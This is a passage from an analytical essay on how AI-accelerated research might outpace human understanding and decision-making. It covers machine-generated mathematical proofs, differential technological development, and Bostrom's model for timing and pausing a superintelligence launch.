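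But waiting for better instruments would not shorten a twenty-year study of whether a treatment prevents dementia, because people would still age at the same rate. Fast researchers might therefore start their slowest experiments first and postpone many of the quicker ones. They would have to choose the slow experiments when they knew least, though, and might have a better idea a year into a twenty-year trial.

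### Results that nobody understands

Chiang (2000), a science-fiction writer, imagined the end point of this development in a one-page story for *Nature*, written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years ago. "Metahumans", whose parents had them genetically altered as embryos, now dominate research and share it through a link between minds that ordinary people cannot use. Human scientists interpret translations of the metahumans' papers, take their devices apart and point detectors at their laboratories. They recently confirmed one interpretation of some ten-year-old papers on genetics.

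The fictional editors defend this work because it adds to what people know and because human scientists may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people gradually catch up with metahumans. The blog post *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls the situation "oddly familiar". Most scientists already depend on results from other fields that they could not check themselves, although someone else can usually explain them.

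That was not true of some machine proofs in 2026. Proof-checking software accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, before anyone could fully explain it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) illustrates the difference with an older case. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then developed a theory that explains which equations such formulas can solve. Mathematicians and physicists still use its central idea, the group, for problems unrelated to solving equations.

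Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides work on a problem into five stages:

1. finding a proof
2. checking it
3. explaining it clearly
4. having other mathematicians absorb and accept it
5. working it into the standard theory of the field.

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, and Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later ones. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable, partly because many applications become feasible only once people have thoroughly digested a theory. AI systems learned mathematics from theories that earlier mathematicians had tidied up in this way.

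AI might take over the explaining too. Tao says AI writing currently often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones, and that even perfectly smooth text can make it hard to see which steps are difficult. But he also describes a test in which experts graded four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. On seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed at most minor revisions.

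The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, sees no reason to think explaining will remain a human job, since a future chatbot might write the ideal textbook for each reader. He worries more that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know how to use it, and reviving the subject would take decades. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that many young researchers already wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense.

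Gowers suggests keeping people involved by giving most of the credit for a machine's proof to whoever explains it, and little to whoever typed the prompt. This might preserve the profession for a while, but it may not preserve the expertise if, as Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine (2025), understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty".

### Whether reliable prediction is enough

Some mathematicians think that a result nobody understands doesn't serve the purpose of research. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. *Math after AI* (2026) replies that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics needs the discoveries AI makes. Both views can be right, because an engineer can use a theorem without knowing why it is true.

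Medicine has long worked this way. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still cannot fully explain how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Doctors can rely on them because they have seen the results in a great many patients. Prediction without explanation is often enough when people can test it easily, many times, and in the conditions where they will use it.

Explanation becomes more valuable where such tests are impossible. A model that has correctly predicted failures in a thousand steel bridges gives little assurance about a bridge made of a new material. Someone who knows why steel cracks can at least work out whether the same process could occur in the new material. The AI model that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity has the same weakness, because its record doesn't show how well it would predict orbits in an unfamiliar kind of solar system.

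Philosophers have argued about machine results since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting a proof too long for anyone to check by hand brings a kind of experiment into mathematics. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can learn about the world even from a model whose workings they cannot follow, provided that other evidence connects its patterns to real causes. Collecting that evidence would often require the slow experiments that the model was supposed to replace.

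Whether human understanding matters also depends on what people want to do. A civilization could be technologically mature without anyone knowing how its technology works. But if a machine designs a microbe that eats plastic, the people who decide whether to release it need to know what could go wrong. If they cannot follow the reasoning about the risks, they can only decide which adviser to trust.

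### Questions that facts do not settle

David Hume pointed out in 1740 that claims about what people ought to do do not follow by logic alone from claims about what is the case. Suppose researchers find a cure for ageing. They could establish how long people would live and what the treatment would cost, but not whether a world where some people live for a thousand years is better than one where many more live for eighty.

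If there are moral truths, as some philosophers think, a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. It might at least expose mistakes in people's reasoning, which would settle some disputes. However, people who rejected its conclusions could not test them by experiment, and two people who agree on all the facts can still care about different things.

New facts would still change which questions people ask. If biologists found a reliable sign that an animal can feel pain, and it turned up in farmed insects, insect welfare would quickly become a large subject. Finding such a sign is difficult. Researchers can compare people's reports of pain with their brain activity, but they cannot ask a bee whether it is in pain, so they would have to assume that the sign means the same thing in bees as in people.

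A discovery about the cosmos could also change what people investigate. Bostrom argued in a 2008 essay that finding simple life on Mars would be bad news. If life had started independently on two neighbouring planets, it would probably be common, and its rarity could not explain why we see no other civilizations. One possibility is that civilizations usually destroy themselves. People would then have reason to shift their attention from whether life exists elsewhere to what ends civilizations.

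### Protective technologies first

If Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is right, continued research will eventually make both useful and dangerous technologies possible. People would then have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over which ones arrive at all. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development.

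Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, distinguish three ways one technology can reduce the risks of another: by making it safer, defending against it or replacing it. For research on dangerous viruses, examples would be better containment, a vaccine that works against many viruses, and a simulation that replaces some experiments with live viruses.

Simple arithmetic only partly supports the intuition that the order of discoveries matters more when they come close together and people have less time to react. Suppose anyone can use a dangerous technology on the day it is discovered, while a protective one takes five years to build and distribute, however fast research goes. The table shows how long people would be without protection.

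| When researchers discover the protection | At the ordinary pace | With research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of progress before the danger | 0 years | 3 years |
| At the same time as the danger | 5 years | 5 years |
| 20 years of progress after the danger | 25 years | 7 years |

Faster research greatly shortens the worst case, so by this measure the order of discoveries matters less than before. But it also removes the safe case, because a lead of 20 years of progress lasts only two calendar years. People would need a lead of 50 years of progress to finish building the protection in time.

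Dangers would also overlap. If a new danger appears with every ten years' worth of progress, and protection against each takes five years to put in place however fast research moves, people at the ordinary pace can finish protecting themselves against one danger before the next appears. With research ten times faster, a new danger would appear every year, and they would be working on five at once. The history of Moderna's vaccine suggests that it is reasonable to assume this kind of delay between design and use.

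Critics of differential development doubt that anyone can predict or control the order of research. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and five years later chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Research can also be both protective and dangerous. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed an AI model designed to avoid toxic drugs to favour toxicity instead. Within six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. Competition is another obstacle, since a country that holds back may fall behind.

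These are good reasons to doubt that people could plan a detailed sequence, but they are less convincing against setting rough priorities. People can fund better air filters and broad vaccines now without predicting the whole future of biology. AI could also make research easier to redirect, because a company could move artificial researchers to another problem within hours. Whoever controls the computers would then have most of the power to set priorities.

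### Who chooses the questions

Companies already make some of these choices. OpenAI decided which 4,000 problems to give the model behind its 722 manuscripts. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 4,000 people have signed, warns that researchers may come to favour questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think they matter. This would resemble the pull towards data-rich topics that Hao and colleagues found.

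Gowers, who did not sign, thinks mathematicians have more power than this suggests. A technology company could not use its money to convince them that dull results are interesting. When mathematicians say that a system can do one thing but not another, companies take the second as a challenge and work on it.

His argument is convincing as long as companies want mathematicians' admiration. It applies less well to drugs or batteries, where paying customers have more influence than scientists. The Leiden Declaration recommends public computing facilities and research laboratories that do not depend on industry for money or management. These would let more people choose the questions, but only if they had enough computing power to run systems comparable to the companies'.

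### Decisions at human speed

However fast technology moves, people will still need time to argue, vote and negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 arriving within a decade. The time between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb would have shrunk from six and a half years to about eight months. Even with the longer period, governments had little idea how to control the weapon when it was first tested. The main treaty against its spread came into force in 1970, 25 years after the test. At ten times the ordinary pace, negotiations of that length would span 250 years of technological progress.

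AI could speed up some of this work by drafting agreements, checking whether countries keep them, or finding compromises that negotiators have missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to develop such tools early. But even with excellent advice available in a second, a parliament would still have to persuade its members and voters, and elections held every four years would not become more frequent when questions arise more often. Governments could save more time by letting AI make the decisions, but people would then no longer be directing the process.

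They could also make some decisions in advance. A government can decide now who may use a new class of weapon, or what evidence a company must provide before it releases a powerful system. Such rules are easiest to write for dangers people can already describe, so they would help least with unexpected discoveries.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

A pause would give human decisions time to catch up, and its value depends on its timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving quickly to AI that matches human abilities and then perhaps pausing briefly before putting it to full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die of something.

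The argument counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now rather than never increases life expectancy when:

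(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Every year of waiting costs lives, because people keep dying of other causes, but it also reduces the risk of the launch. Bostrom's equations imply that waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to:

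risk at launch = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m1 is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table gives some results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
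| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because waiting achieves too little if the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast. In the first row, launching immediately is optimal under the model even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

These figures assume that people stop ageing as soon as the launch succeeds. If a cure took another 20 years, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise only from eight months to ten months. But many people care less about benefits in the distant future. If each year of life counts 3% less for every year it lies ahead, the best wait is 2.6 years with an immediate cure and almost ten years with a cure that takes 20 years. The speed of medical research after superintelligence can therefore greatly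 affect how long to wait before launch.

Bostrom bases his case for pausing late on a version of the model in which safety research speeds up once the system is finished. Researchers could then study the system itself and use its help, so he expects very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In this version, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. He also suggests testing the system repeatedly and using the results to decide when to launch.

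The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Critics object that people also care about their descendants and whether humanity survives, so everyone dying at once is much worse than the same number of people dying of old age. Bostrom leaves future generations' interests for later work. He notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if those interests count and waiting reduces the risk of extinction. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

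Even people who accept Bostrom's framework would disagree about the launch date. The old and the ill gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy have more time to wait for lower risk. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He also grants that progress against ageing without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay. For example, if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching.

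The plan also requires someone to be able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which may be too short even for the pauses his own model recommends. A longer pause would need governments to agree, and he warns that such agreements could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He objects to pausing too early because people might see it as pointless and refuse to pause later. But if developers moved fast until the last stage, governments would have very little time to negotiate the agreement that a longer pause requires.
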